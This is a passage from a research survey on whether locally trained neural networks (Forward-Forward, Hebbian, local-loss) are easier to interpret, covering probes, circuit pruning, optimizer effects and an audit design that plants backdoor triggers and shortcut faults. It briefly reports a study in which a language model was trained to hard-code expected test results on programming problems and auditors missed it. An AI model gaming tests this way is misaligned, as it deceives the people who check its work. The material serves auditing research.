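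Even single-neuron probes are circular in networks that assign neurons to classes, and the same problem arises in regression. *Forward-Forward Learning for Regression* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to predict quantities such as a household's energy use. It divides the range of possible values into 16, 32 or 64 intervals, depending on the layer, and gives each interval its own group of neurons. Each layer learns to make the right group most active. A probe for "high energy use" would find neurons that respond to it because the designers assigned neurons to high values.

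A probe can be trained alongside the network without causing this problem if its errors don't reach the network. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* trains its probe at the same time as the network but blocks the probe's gradient. A fresh probe fitted after training performed equally well, as expected if the first probe had no influence on the features.

### Concepts that training never used

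The fairest concepts to probe for are ones that were not part of any training loss, such as colour, texture, position and background. These are hard to separate from class in photographs. If every ship in the test set is on water and nothing else is, a ship detector gets a perfect score for "water". To avoid this, an experimenter can cut objects out of photographs and paste them onto different backgrounds, at different positions and in different tints, with every class appearing equally often in every combination. Single-neuron probes on these images would also be a good way to check Tang and colleagues' description of a neuron that responds to water in the background.

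In convolutional networks, averaging each filter's activation over the image removes most of the information about an object's position, so a probe for position should read the activations before this step. *BlueGlass* (2025) fits two linear probes per layer, one for an object's class and one for the four coordinates of its bounding box. It trains them to match the model's own predictions instead of the true labels, which shows how early in the network a probe can predict the model's output.

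The untrained copy of each network is again an essential baseline, because random filters preserve a lot of information about colour and position. The experimenter should report how much each rule gained or lost relative to that copy.

*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger's comparison of four learning rules, lacks this baseline. Its untrained network had no trained classifier on top, so its 10.0% accuracy is the result of guessing. We therefore can't tell how much of the STDP network's 57.4% accuracy is due to STDP.

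### Information loss under greedy training

Greedy training optimizes one layer or block at a time and then freezes it. Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon showed in 2019 that supervised greedy training could make classes easier to separate from one layer to the next. According to *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (Mansur and Zylberberg, 2026), their method performed nearly as well as backpropagation in networks with eleven layers, but only with auxiliary classifiers that had several layers.

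Better separation does not mean that a layer contains more information. If each layer $h_l$ depends only on the layer before it, then for any concept $c$

$$I(h_{l+1};c) \leq I(h_l;c)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. Later layers can make a concept easier to read but cannot recover what an earlier layer has discarded. A layer trained to predict the class immediately has no reason to keep details that would be useful only in combination with later processing. Wang and colleagues identified this problem in 2021, and Mansur and Zylberberg describe it as a major limitation of local learning.

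Forward-Forward seems to have the same weakness. *A Study of Forward-Forward Algorithm for Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) trained networks on artificial tasks, such as solving jigsaws made from images, then reused them for classification. Forward-Forward usually performed close to backpropagation on the training tasks, though the gaps were wider on jigsaws and on harder data sets. Its features transferred less well to classification than backpropagation's did.

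Probes for unused concepts would show whether a layer's neurons look clearer only because the layer has discarded information about things such as background and texture, especially if the experimenter tries nonlinear probes before concluding that the information is gone. The loss isn't always bad for an auditor, because if a layer really contains no trace of a yellow square in the corner, no later layer can respond to that square unless a connection bypasses the layer.

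### Width and self-supervised training

Mansur and Zylberberg tested whether wider layers reduce the disadvantage of greedy training. They used convolutional networks with four or eight layers and a self-supervised loss called Barlow Twins, which trains a network to produce matching outputs for two distorted versions of an image while keeping the output units uncorrelated. Training used no class labels, so probing for class was not circular. Their probe was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image using the labels of the images with the most similar activations.

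On CIFAR-10, making the four-layer network 32 times wider raised accuracy by 14.76 points under greedy training and 7.97 points under end-to-end training. Making the eight-layer network 16 times wider raised it by 12.01 and 0.07 points, respectively. The widest four-layer network was more accurate under greedy training than under end-to-end training in all three runs, even though Mansur and Zylberberg had tuned the settings for end-to-end training.

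Much of that final lead came from the end-to-end network getting worse late in training. In one run, it peaked at 77.43% after 260 passes through the data and fell to 75.39% by the end, while the greedy network peaked at 78.29% and stayed near that level. The greedy network therefore led by almost three points at the end of training, but its peak was less than one point higher. The two networks also differ in the number of losses as well as the path of the errors, because the greedy network has a loss at every layer and the end-to-end network has one only at the top.

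These results support the idea that width helps a local rule preserve useful information. They don't show that width gives concepts their own neurons, because rotating the activations doesn't affect the nearest-neighbour probe either. Rotation also doesn't affect the two geometric measures that Mansur and Zylberberg use to explain the greedy network's advantage. These measures describe how evenly class differences are spread over directions and how large they are relative to variation within classes.

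### Self-Contrastive Forward-Forward

*Self-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most extensive probe results for an unsupervised Forward-Forward method. Each positive example is an image added to itself, and each negative example is the sum of two different images. After training, Chen, Liu and colleagues freeze the network and fit a linear classifier to its activations.

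Chen and colleagues' classifier reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-10, compared with 80.3% for SoftHebb, the Hebbian method with soft competition. But their classifier combines pooled activations from all three layers, while SoftHebb's uses only the last. Their result therefore doesn't measure the third layer alone, and accuracy rises with depth partly because the classifier receives more inputs. On STL-10, combining the third and fourth layers adds about one percentage point over using the fourth alone.

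Their method also slightly outperforms backpropagation on STL-10, at 77.30% against 77.02%. But STL-10 has few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, and the supervised backpropagation network could learn only from the labelled ones. Chen and colleagues list 89.7% for SimCLR, a self-supervised method that uses backpropagation. SimCLR differs from their method in more than the learning rule, but its result makes it hard to attribute their method's small lead to local learning.

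Chen and colleagues report scores on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 that are about 6 and 11 points higher than those Tang and colleagues list for the same method. Differences in architecture or in the classifier could explain this. Anyone comparing probes should retrain all the networks under one set-up instead of copying accuracies from different papers.

In a smaller experiment with recordings of spoken digits, Chen and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step. The classifier scored 80.78% with random hidden weights, 90.33% after self-contrastive training and 96.00% with backpropagation. Local training therefore achieved about 63% of the improvement that backpropagation made over random weights. Many other experiments lack the random-weight baseline, which is needed to see how much of the score comes from training.

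### Comparing layers across learning rules

*Spatio-Temporal Decoupled Learning for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) comes closer to the comparison needed here because it fits linear probes to each layer of networks trained with several learning rules. The networks communicate through brief pulses, and the reference method is backpropagation through time, which sends errors back through both layers and time steps. Linear separability under the paper's own decoupled method closely follows the reference at every layer, while DECOLLE, another local method, has lower separability in all layers.

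DECOLLE trains each layer through a fixed random classifier, and the paper attributes the poor results to this. Local losses therefore don't guarantee that classes will be easy to decode from a layer, even though probing for them is circular when the layer was trained to predict them. The design of the auxiliary classifier can matter as much as locality, so a study that tests only one local method could easily draw the wrong conclusion about local learning in general.

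No published study appears to have measured the gap between single neurons and whole layers in locally trained networks. Self-Contrastive Forward-Forward would be a good place to start because it uses no labels until the final classifier. Before passing the signal on, Chen and colleagues subtract the average activation across channels and set negative results to zero, which they note adds a simple form of competition and promotes sparsity. This step could also concentrate concepts in fewer neurons, so the experimenter should probe the activations before and after it and apply the same step to a backpropagation network.

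### Readable concepts that the network ignores

A successful probe shows that a concept is present in a layer, but not that the network uses it. For example, if a layer preserves the background of every photograph, a probe would read the background perfectly even if the next layer had no weights that respond to it.

To test whether the network uses the information in a neuron, the experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. In activation patching, for example, the experimenter takes two images that differ only in the background, replaces the suspected neuron's activation for the first image with its activation for the second, and runs the rest of the network. If the prediction moves toward the one for the second image, and patching randomly chosen neurons has no such effect, the network uses the information that neuron carries.

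## Comparing circuits

Patching tests one suspected neuron at a time, but most computations involve many neurons. A circuit is the set of neurons and connections that carries out a particular computation, such as telling sevens from ones. Topographic training appears to make circuits smaller without making individual neurons easier to interpret. Local learning could do the same, and scores for individual neurons wouldn't measure that benefit.

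### Finding a circuit

The experimenter chooses one behaviour, a set of inputs that require it, and a score, such as accuracy on images of sevens and ones. They then delete neurons and measure how far the score drops.

The simplest way to delete a neuron is to set its activation to zero, but this exaggerates the importance of neurons that are always active. If a neuron outputs 5 for every image, the next layer's weights have adjusted to that constant, so zeroing the neuron causes damage even though it carries no information. Replacing the activation with its average over many inputs avoids this problem. Sager and colleagues found 20 to 50 always-active neurons in some of their networks. Zeroing them seemed to have large effects, but replacing them with their averages changed test accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

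Replacing activations with their averages can also reveal neurons that patching misses. Suppose each pair of images shows the same digit against two backgrounds. Patching between them finds the neurons that carry the background but misses any neuron that both images activate equally, even if the computation depends on it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) found that, for this reason, using averages gave much more complete circuits in language models.

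If two neurons carry the same signal and either is enough, deleting only one changes nothing, so testing each neuron separately makes both look useless. Greedy pruning handles this better by removing the neuron whose deletion lowers the score least, retesting all the others, and repeating until the score falls below a chosen limit. For a layer of 256 neurons, the full sequence takes $256 + 255 + \dots + 1 = 32{,}896$ tests. The method finds a small circuit, though not necessarily the smallest one, because an early removal can rule out a better combination later.

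*Good Subnetworks Provably Exist* (2020) works in the opposite direction, starting with an empty layer and repeatedly adding the neuron that gives the lowest loss. It then retrains the selected neurons. Circuit analysis has to skip this step because retraining could change what the neurons compute.

Finally, the experimenter checks that keeping only the circuit preserves the behaviour and that deleting only the circuit destroys it. Deleting random sets of components of the same size shows how much damage to expect from any deletion that large.

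### Using gradients on networks trained without them

Greedy pruning becomes slow in large networks, and gradients offer a shortcut. If $L$ is the loss on the chosen behaviour, replacing activation $a_i$ with its average $\bar a_i$ changes the loss on one input by approximately

$$\Delta L_i \approx (\bar a_i - a_i)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}$$

so one backward pass estimates the effect of every neuron at once.

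A network trained without backpropagation usually still has these gradients. A trained Forward-Forward network is an ordinary function of its input, and the stop-gradient between its layers matters only during training. The experimenter can remove it for the analysis without changing the weights.

Spiking and binary networks are exceptions because their neurons jump between two outputs, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. One option is to replace the jump's slope with that of a smooth curve, which gives a biased but often useful estimate. Another is greedy pruning or selection, which needs no gradients because it only compares losses.

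### One algorithm, many possible circuits

Two networks can compute the same thing with different numbers of neurons. It therefore helps to distinguish the algorithm, the procedure a network follows, from the circuit that carries it out. Differences in circuit size are easiest to interpret when every network uses the same known algorithm.

Modular addition makes this possible. In the version Sager and colleagues used, the network receives two numbers from 0 to 30 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 31. For 25 and 10, the answer is 4. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons on 60% of the 961 possible pairs. It fitted these pairs within about 100 passes through the data but got almost none of the others right, and began to generalize only hundreds of passes later. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

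Networks that generalize on this task usually treat each number as an angle on a circle. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $2\pi k a/31$. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a full turn subtracts 31 automatically. The network then scores each candidate answer $c$ by roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{31}\right)$$

which is highest when $c$ is correct. This is a Fourier computation, because it represents numbers through waves of a few frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a network's ability to represent the solution this way does not imply that training has to find it. Whether different learning rules arrive at the same algorithm is therefore a question for experiment.

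To check this, Sager and colleagues removed all but the strongest input frequencies and measured how many each network needed to recover 95% of its accuracy. A network trained with backpropagation needed 6.7 of the 15 frequencies on average, while one trained with deep feedback control, in which a controller steers the activity toward a target, needed 9.3. When they fitted the formula above to the networks' outputs, it explained 57% of the variance under backpropagation and 90% under feedback control.

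The 43% left unexplained under backpropagation probably doesn't reflect a second algorithm, because the fitted formula alone classified every held-out pair correctly and the remainder differed between training runs. The networks' outputs were also about as similar across learning rules as across runs of one rule. A further test ruled out a known alternative, the "pizza" algorithm, in every network that generalized. These results are good evidence for a shared algorithm, although the networks can differ in which frequencies they use and how strongly.

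*Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) found a similar separation when comparing networks that generalize suddenly with ones that learn steadily. Both kinds learned Fourier features but encoded them differently.

### The participation ratio

Sager and colleagues measured circuit size from each neuron's outgoing weights, since a neuron with tiny outgoing weights has little effect on the next layer. Let $a_j$ now stand for the length of neuron $j$'s outgoing weight vector, its outgoing norm. To get the participation ratio of a layer with $n$ neurons, they square the sum of the norms and divide it by $n$ times the sum of the squared norms:

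$$PR = \frac{(a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n)^2}{n\,(a_1^2 + a_2^2 + \dots + a_n^2)}$$

It is 1 if all neurons have equal norms and $1/n$ if only one has a nonzero norm. Multiplying it by $n$ gives the effective number of neurons.

If four neurons have outgoing norms of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the sum is 4 and the sum of squares is 10, so the ratio is $16/(4 \times 10) = 0.4$ and the effective number is 1.6. Two neurons have some influence, but the second counts for less than a full neuron because its norm is smaller. With norms of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the effective number would be 2.

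Outgoing norms can be misleading. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes its outgoing norm but not what the network computes. Sager and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with two other quantities: the outgoing norm times the neuron's average activation, and how much deleting the neuron changes the correct answer's score.

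### Circuit sizes under three learning rules

| Learning rule | Participation ratio | Effective neurons (of 256) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation with Adam | 0.60 | 154 | 99.8% |
| Deep feedback control | 0.92 | 235 | 100% |
| Backpropagation with equalized credit | 0.99 | 254 | 97.6% |

The backpropagation network left about 84 neurons nearly unused, with outgoing norms below a tenth of the layer's average. Feedback control spread the same algorithm over most of the layer. The second row alone is not enough to conclude that local learning produces more distributed circuits.

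The third row shows why that would be premature. A neuron's credit is the learning signal it receives, here the gradient $g_j$ of its incoming weights. Sager and colleagues kept backpropagation but rescaled these gradients so that every neuron in the first hidden layer received the same amount of credit:

$$\tilde g_j = g_j\,\frac{\bar g}{\lVert g_j\rVert}$$

where $\bar g$ is the average length of the gradients in the layer. The direction of each gradient stays the same. This small change to ordinary backpropagation distributed the circuit even more than feedback control did. The other two measures also rose, from 0.34 to 0.81 when weighted by activation and from 0.42 to 0.80 when based on deletion, so the effect isn't just a matter of rescaled weights.

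Feedback control is also a poor example of local learning. Each layer's weight update uses only signals available at that layer, but the controller's feedback reaches the layer through a matrix calculated from the forward weights of the layers above. Its error comes from a squared-error loss, whereas the backpropagation networks minimized cross-entropy, so the networks in the first two rows differ in their objective as well as in how credit is assigned to their neurons.

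### The effect of the optimizer

The unequal circuits come largely from weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. In the standard networks, the decay term is added to the gradient before Adam rescales the sum. Adam takes steps of similar size regardless of the size of its input. If a weight's gradient is 0.0001 and its decay term is 0.001, Adam scales both up together, and most of a full-sized step goes into shrinking the weight. The weights of neurons that receive little credit therefore shrink toward zero.

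Two controls support this explanation. Rescaling each neuron's decay without changing its gradient gave a participation ratio of 0.993. Equalizing the gradients while keeping each neuron's original ratio of gradient to decay gave 0.574, close to the ordinary value.

The optimizer alone can have the same effect. Among eight alternatives to Adam, all used with backpropagation, seven gave ratios between 0.47 and 0.61. The eighth, Nero, which normalizes the gradient separately for each neuron and uses no weight decay, gave 0.99. AdamW, a common variant of Adam that applies weight decay outside the rescaling step, gave 0.91. Dropout raised the ratio to between 0.95 and 0.99, which confirms that the networks being compared must use the same dropout.

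Comparing a local rule trained with AdamW to backpropagation trained with Adam and the older form of weight decay could therefore show a large difference unrelated to locality. Training can even rearrange a finished circuit. Sager and colleagues took a network that had already generalized and switched it to equalized credit. Its ratio rose from 0.60 to above 0.95 within 300 passes, while its test accuracy stayed above 98%.

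The size of the effect varies between tasks. Equalizing credit raised the ratio from 0.15 to 0.96 on the task of deciding whether an odd number of three particular bits are set. On MNIST, an ordinary backpropagation network already scored 0.99, so no local rule could have looked more distributed. In a language model with 30 million parameters, balancing the decay reduced the share of nearly unused neurons from 24% to 1.3%, and AdamW reduced it to 0.9%. The mechanism is therefore not confined to arithmetic, although there may be little for this measure to detect on image tasks.

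### Rules that only memorized

Several learning rules never produced a circuit worth measuring. Feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random weights, fitted the training pairs, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed near zero for 15,000 passes. Direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error straight to each layer, and sign-SGD, which keeps only the sign of each gradient, had the same result. A constructed rule that added a fixed sideways push to the gradient also failed, but versions in which the push changed at every step or faded over time succeeded.

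Sager and colleagues explain the split through weight decay. Once a network fits the training data, it can still change its weights in directions that leave its training outputs the same. Decay normally shrinks the weights along these directions, which favours the simpler, general solution. A learning signal that isn't a true gradient can keep pushing along them and stop the weights from shrinking. At the end of training, the leftover weight in these directions averaged between 5.3 and 8.5 for the learning rules that generalized, and between 26 and 135 for those that memorized. Among runs of the same rule, no single threshold on this measure early in training separated those that would generalize from those that wouldn't.

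These failures leave feedback control as the only established alternative to backpropagation in the circuit comparison. Feedback control depends on the forward weights much as backpropagation does. Sager and colleagues didn't test Forward-Forward, Hebbian rules or layer-wise local losses.

### Deletion, pruning and transfer

They also tested how concentrated and distributed circuits differ in practice. The concentrated network below was trained with ordinary backpropagation and Adam, and the distributed one with fully equalized credit. Deletion tolerance is the average test accuracy as the share of deleted neurons rises from 0 to 80%.

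| Test | Concentrated | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance to random deletion | 0.674 | 0.770 |
| Tolerance when the largest norms go first | 0.332 | 0.581 |
| Most damaging deletions needed to bring accuracy below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Share removable by smallest norm, accuracy above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Neurons removable by greedy pruning, accuracy above 90% | 191 | 160 |
| Passes needed to learn subtraction | 640 | 1,540 |
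| Passes needed to learn multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 |

The distributed network withstands damage better because it depends less on any one neuron. Feedback control falls in between, with tolerances of 0.725 and 0.518 in the first two tests. Such robustness could make a network harder to audit, since deleting one neuron at a time would reveal less.

The concentrated network is easier to prune, mainly because its nearly unused neurons can be removed without hurting performance. These neurons also help it learn subtraction, which needs the same frequencies as addition. Learning subtraction took 652 passes with them and 1,204 without them. Training from scratch took 1,410, and the distributed network gained nothing from having learned addition first. On multiplication, which doesn't share the frequencies, both networks were slower than one trained from scratch, which took 1,200 passes. Idle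 neurons can therefore come into use during further training, so an auditor who has dismissed them should check them again afterward.

The study has no pruning or transfer results for feedback control, so the last four rows of the table provide no direct evidence about alternatives to backpropagation.

Participation and the size of a pruned circuit can also disagree. In another set of runs, Sager and colleagues counted the first-layer neurons that pruning kept at 95% test accuracy:

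| Training | Layer width | Participation ratio | Kept by greedy pruning | Kept by smallest-norm pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 256 | 0.59 | 70 | 88 |
| Adam, equalized credit | 256 | 0.99 | 155 | 215 |
| AdamW | 256 | 0.93 | 77 | 142 |
| Adam | 2,048 | 0.17 | 73 | 143 |
| Adam, equalized credit | 2,048 | 1.00 | 171 | 1,692 |
| Adam, trainable strength for each neuron | 2,048 | 0.01 | 18 | 18 |

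The AdamW network spreads its outgoing norms almost evenly, yet it needs about as few neurons as the ordinary Adam network. A network with equal norms uses many neurons, but some of them may be redundant. The measured increase in circuit size also depends on the pruning method. At a width of 2,048, equalizing credit makes the circuit 2.4 times larger by one method and 12 times larger by the other.

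The last row comes from networks in which each neuron has its own trainable strength, which also decays. Their circuits needed only 14 to 22 neurons, depending on the run. Circuit size differed ninefold between these networks and the equalized ones, even though both were trained with backpropagation, so a smaller circuit in a locally trained network may not be due to the local rule.

### Whether small circuits are easier to audit

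The obvious argument for small circuits is that an auditor has less to read. At ten minutes per neuron, 70 neurons would take about 12 hours and 155 would take about 26.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI provide better evidence. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. One circuit, which selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string, has just 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in it detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes the two types.

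In another model, the researchers traced how the network determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They expected a very long list to dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did, even in ordinary dense models of similar ability. The small circuit let them predict a fault before seeing it, which is close to what an auditor does.

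*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the evidence for interpretability to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models had explanations that passed the paper's tests, far more than in dense models.

There are also good reasons to doubt that a circuit's size is what matters, since a large circuit can have a short explanation. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to add numbers modulo 23. All 512 took part with nearly equal strength, but a few rules summarize their more than 23,000 weights. Each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights follow cosine waves that share a frequency, the outgoing wave's phase is twice the incoming one's, and within each frequency the phases are spread evenly around the circle. The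 neurons then work like a majority vote in which individual errors cancel out.

Sager and colleagues found a similar result. On average, 67% of a neuron's input power was at its strongest frequency in the ordinary network, compared with 88% in the network with equalized credit, which had the larger circuit. The neurons in the larger circuit were therefore more selective, and might well look more monosemantic in neuron scoring. A small circuit could even be small because each neuron does several jobs. They didn't ask people to explain either network, so their study doesn't show which would be easier to understand.

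The more serious problem for auditing is that a circuit covers only a behaviour someone has already chosen to study. Pruning a digit classifier to keep its accuracy on ordinary images would probably remove any neuron that responds only to a yellow square in the corner. The resulting circuit would be small and readable, but it would lack a fault that the full network still had. Gao and colleagues think the quotation-mark circuit might be traceable without data from the task, because its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network. They expect the bracket circuit to be hard to trace without such data, because its six components have 283 connections.

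### Circuit size at matched loss

Gao and colleagues' method is still the best available template for comparing circuits because it matches the models' performance twice. They first select a sparse and a dense model with similar loss on general Python code. They then prune both models until each reaches the same loss on a specific task, and compare the sizes of the remaining circuits.

They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible continuations of a piece of code. For each model and task, every node gets a switch $m_i$ that is either 1 or 0. Here a node is a neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes information. Its activation becomes

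$$m_i\,a_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar a_i$$

so that switching a node off replaces it with its average. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the switches, to minimize

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_i m_i$$

A switch jumps between two values, so the researchers use the gradient of a smooth curve in place of the switch's own. They then adjust the number of nodes until the task loss reaches the target, usually 0.15, and count the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes. The final measure is the geometric mean of these counts over the 20 tasks, which keeps one very large circuit from dominating the result.

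At any given target, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's. Deleting these circuits badly damaged performance on the tasks, which suggests that the models rely on them. Both models were trained with backpropagation, so the difference came from restricting the weights. However, this restriction means that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

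The method has weaknesses that would also affect a comparison of learning rules. Searching with learned switches found much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by gradient, so a poor search can make a circuit look large. To limit this, Gao and colleagues ran 256 searches with different settings for every combination of model and task. Replacing a node with its average is also a weaker test than replacing it with values from random inputs, and in early experiments their circuits did much worse on the stricter test. Gao and colleagues describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability. Each of their three detailed explanations took a researcher about a day, and they had picked those tasks because the circuits looked simple.

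### Applying the measure to local rules

No published study appears to have made this comparison for Forward-Forward, Hebbian or local-loss networks. Two arXiv searches, one for circuits in networks trained without backpropagation and one for pruning in Forward-Forward networks, found none. Adamson says that the internal behaviour of Forward-Forward networks has received little attention.

For image networks, the tasks could be choices between two classes, such as cats and dogs, or between two backgrounds. Each needs a loss that means the same thing for every learning rule. Forward-Forward's own loss won't do, because it measures whether a layer's goodness is on the correct side of a threshold. The experimenter can instead turn the total goodness $G_c$ for each label $c$ into a probability,

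$$p_c = \frac{e^{sG_c}}{\sum_k e^{sG_k}}$$

and calculate the usual classification loss from it. The scale $s$ has to be fitted on separate images, since otherwise a network could seem worse just because its goodness values are large. Gao and colleagues make a similar adjustment to their models' outputs after pruning.

Forward-Forward circuits have no single output layer, because every layer contributes to the total goodness. Normalization can make a circuit fail even when no important neuron is missing. If switching off neurons halves the length of a layer's activation vector, dividing by that length doubles every remaining activation. Dividing by the length recorded in the intact network avoids this, and reporting results both ways would show how much the rescaling matters.

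In Hebbian networks with winner-take-all competition, deleting a winner lets another neuron win, so the pruned network can use neurons that were silent in the original. Researchers can keep the original winners fixed to measure what each neuron contributed, or rerun the competition to test whether other neurons can take its place. The separate classifier on top should be the same kind for every network and stay frozen during pruning.

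Local losses are simpler to handle because the hidden layers' auxiliary classifiers play no part in the network's final prediction, so they don't belong to its circuit. The experimenter can also use these classifiers to find the smallest circuit that supports each layer's own prediction and see how circuit size changes with depth.

Counting connections would favour any rule that sets weights to zero. In a dense network, 20 neurons feeding 20 others always have 400 connections, but if 90% of the weights were zero, they would have about 40. Some Hebbian rules produce that many zeros because they forbid negative weights, so networks trained with them should be compared with a backpropagation control under the same restriction. The number of neurons is also worth reporting.

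The results on optimizers suggest including backpropagation with both Adam and AdamW. If those two differ from each other as much as either differs from the local rule, there is no good reason to credit locality for the difference. A weight-sparse network trained with backpropagation would also be a useful reference, because it shows how much smaller circuits can become when the network is designed for that.

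A first experiment could use modular addition with local losses, which would take little compute. The network that He and colleagues studied solves the task with one hidden layer, so in a two-layer network the first layer could learn the whole algorithm from its own auxiliary classifier, leaving little for the second layer to compute. The circuit might then be smaller than under backpropagation, for a reason that an auditor could easily check. It is unknown whether such a network would generalize, because networks trained with many of the other rules only memorized.

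## Testing whether an auditor finds planted faults

Suppose an image classifier calls almost any large animal on grass a cow. One of its neurons responds only to grass and another only to four-legged animals. Both are monosemantic, and an auditor who examined them would see nothing wrong, because any good classifier of outdoor photographs might have such neurons. The fault is that the grass neuron's outgoing weights raise the score for "cow" too much. A circuit analysis of cow pictures would expose those weights, but the auditor would first need a reason to investigate that class.

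An auditor may miss a fault even when a feature points toward it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder had a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. The automated auditors still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

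The direct test of auditability is to plant a fault in networks trained with each learning rule, give the networks to auditors without telling them what the fault is, and count how often they find it.

### Planting the same fault in both networks

Three kinds of fault are suitable for image networks. The training images can contain a misleading background cue, such as grass behind nearly every cow; a mislabelled subgroup, such as white trucks labelled "car"; or a trigger patch, such as a yellow square that always appears with the label "5". For Forward-Forward, the patch should be well away from the label pixels.

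The two networks in a pair share a random seed and the same faulty images. Each also needs a control network trained on the same images without the fault.

The experimenter then measures how strongly each network learned the fault. For a background or a patch, the fault strength is

$$F = P(\text{wrong label} \mid \text{cue}) - P(\text{wrong label} \mid \text{no cue})$$

on the same test images with and without the cue. If a network answers "5" for 95% of other digits with the square and 2% without it, $F$ is 93 points. For a mislabelled subgroup, the experimenter can compare the faulty network's errors on that subgroup with its clean partner's. With 1,000 test images and rates near 95%, the difference between two networks' rates has a standard error of about one percentage point, so it is easy to check that they match to within five.

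Faults of different kinds can't be matched this way, because a strong fault isn't necessarily easy to find. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun et al., 2024) used an image network with 16 planted triggers. Triggers based on a visual style, such as wood grain, worked 82–100% of the time, while those based on an ordinary object, such as a fork, worked only 18–43% of the time. Yet interpretability tools have helped people find all the object triggers and have mostly failed to reveal the style triggers. A comparison between learning rules should therefore use the same faults for every rule.

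### When the local network never learned the fault

Some local networks may not learn the fault at all. *The Trifecta* points out that a Forward-Forward layer can separate its training data well by keeping or rescaling the features it receives, without learning anything useful. In *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) train SoftHebb's hidden layers without targets or error signals, so only the classifier on top can learn that a yellow square means "5". A hidden neuron may still respond to the square because the square appears often.

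Networks that did not learn the fault can make locally trained networks look easier to audit than they are. In a hypothetical test, all 20 backpropagation networks learned the fault, but only ten of 20 local networks did. Auditors report the square in 12 of the backpropagation networks, in six of the ten local networks that learned the fault, and in all ten that did not, because a neat square detector is easy to spot. Counting every report as a success gives 80% for the local rule and 60% for backpropagation. Among networks that have the fault, the figure is 60% for both.

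Deleting neurons can mislead in the same way. If an auditor deletes the square detector and squares then have no effect on the network's output, the repair seems to have worked, but squares may have had no effect before the deletion either.

The remedy is to set a minimum fault strength in advance, analyze only the networks that reach it, and report how many networks were excluded for each learning rule. A rule that makes networks resistant to bad labels would be valuable, but this resistance is a form of robustness, not auditability. If many local networks are excluded, the remaining ones may be unusual. Training extra backpropagation networks on fewer faulty images would then produce weaker faults, closer in strength to those in typical local networks, so the two could be compared.

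No published study appears to have planted a fault in a locally trained network and measured whether auditors find it. *Data Poisoning-based Backdoor Attack Framework against Supervised Learning Rules* (Jin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that spiking networks learned planted triggers under three learning rules, with some differences in robustness, but all three rules rely on backpropagation.

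### The audit and its outcomes

The auditors can be people or language models with access to analysis tools. They should all have the same tools and time limit, and should not know whether a given network has a fault. Hiding the learning rule is harder, because label pixels or mostly positive weights would reveal that a network was trained with Forward-Forward. A common interface that shows each neuron's activations, the images that activate it most and its effect on the prediction would help. Recruiting auditors who don't know what the study expects to find would also help.

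The experimenter also has to decide whether to give auditors a clean network for comparison. In the competition, two of the five teams identified all four secret triggers, and both had compared the faulty network with a clean one. Real auditors often have no clean copy, so the main test should probably not provide one.

The test needs a strict definition of detection. In the competition, 100 people per method looked at a tool's output and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) introduced the benchmark's first version, in which the best method had a 49% success rate. Writing a report that names both the cue and its effect is a harder test, and a judge who doesn't know which learning rule trained the network can compare the report with the planted fault.

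The test includes clean networks to measure false alarms, which could easily reverse a result. Suppose auditors detect 70% of the faults in locally trained networks but raise false alarms on 30% of the clean ones, while for networks trained with backpropagation they detect 60% and raise false alarms on 5%. If one network in 20 is faulty, only 11% of the alarms about locally trained networks are correct, compared with 39% for backpropagation. Auditors might well raise more false alarms when neurons are readable, because they can build a plausible story around almost any neuron with a clear meaning.

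The most useful measure of audit speed is the share of planted faults found by the end of each hour. The average time of successful audits can mislead, because a method that finds only the easiest faults will look fast.

Finally, the experimenter deletes the units that the auditor blames, replacing their activations with averages from clean images, and calculates

$$\frac{F_{\text{before}} - F_{\text{after}}}{F_{\text{before}}}$$

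If $F$ falls from 93 points to 10, the deletion has removed 89% of the fault. Random deletions again serve as a baseline, and accuracy on ordinary images shows how much the deletion damaged the network's other behavior. This result should be reported separately from the detection rate because an auditor can describe a fault correctly and still attribute it to the wrong neurons.

### Auditors who see only inputs and outputs

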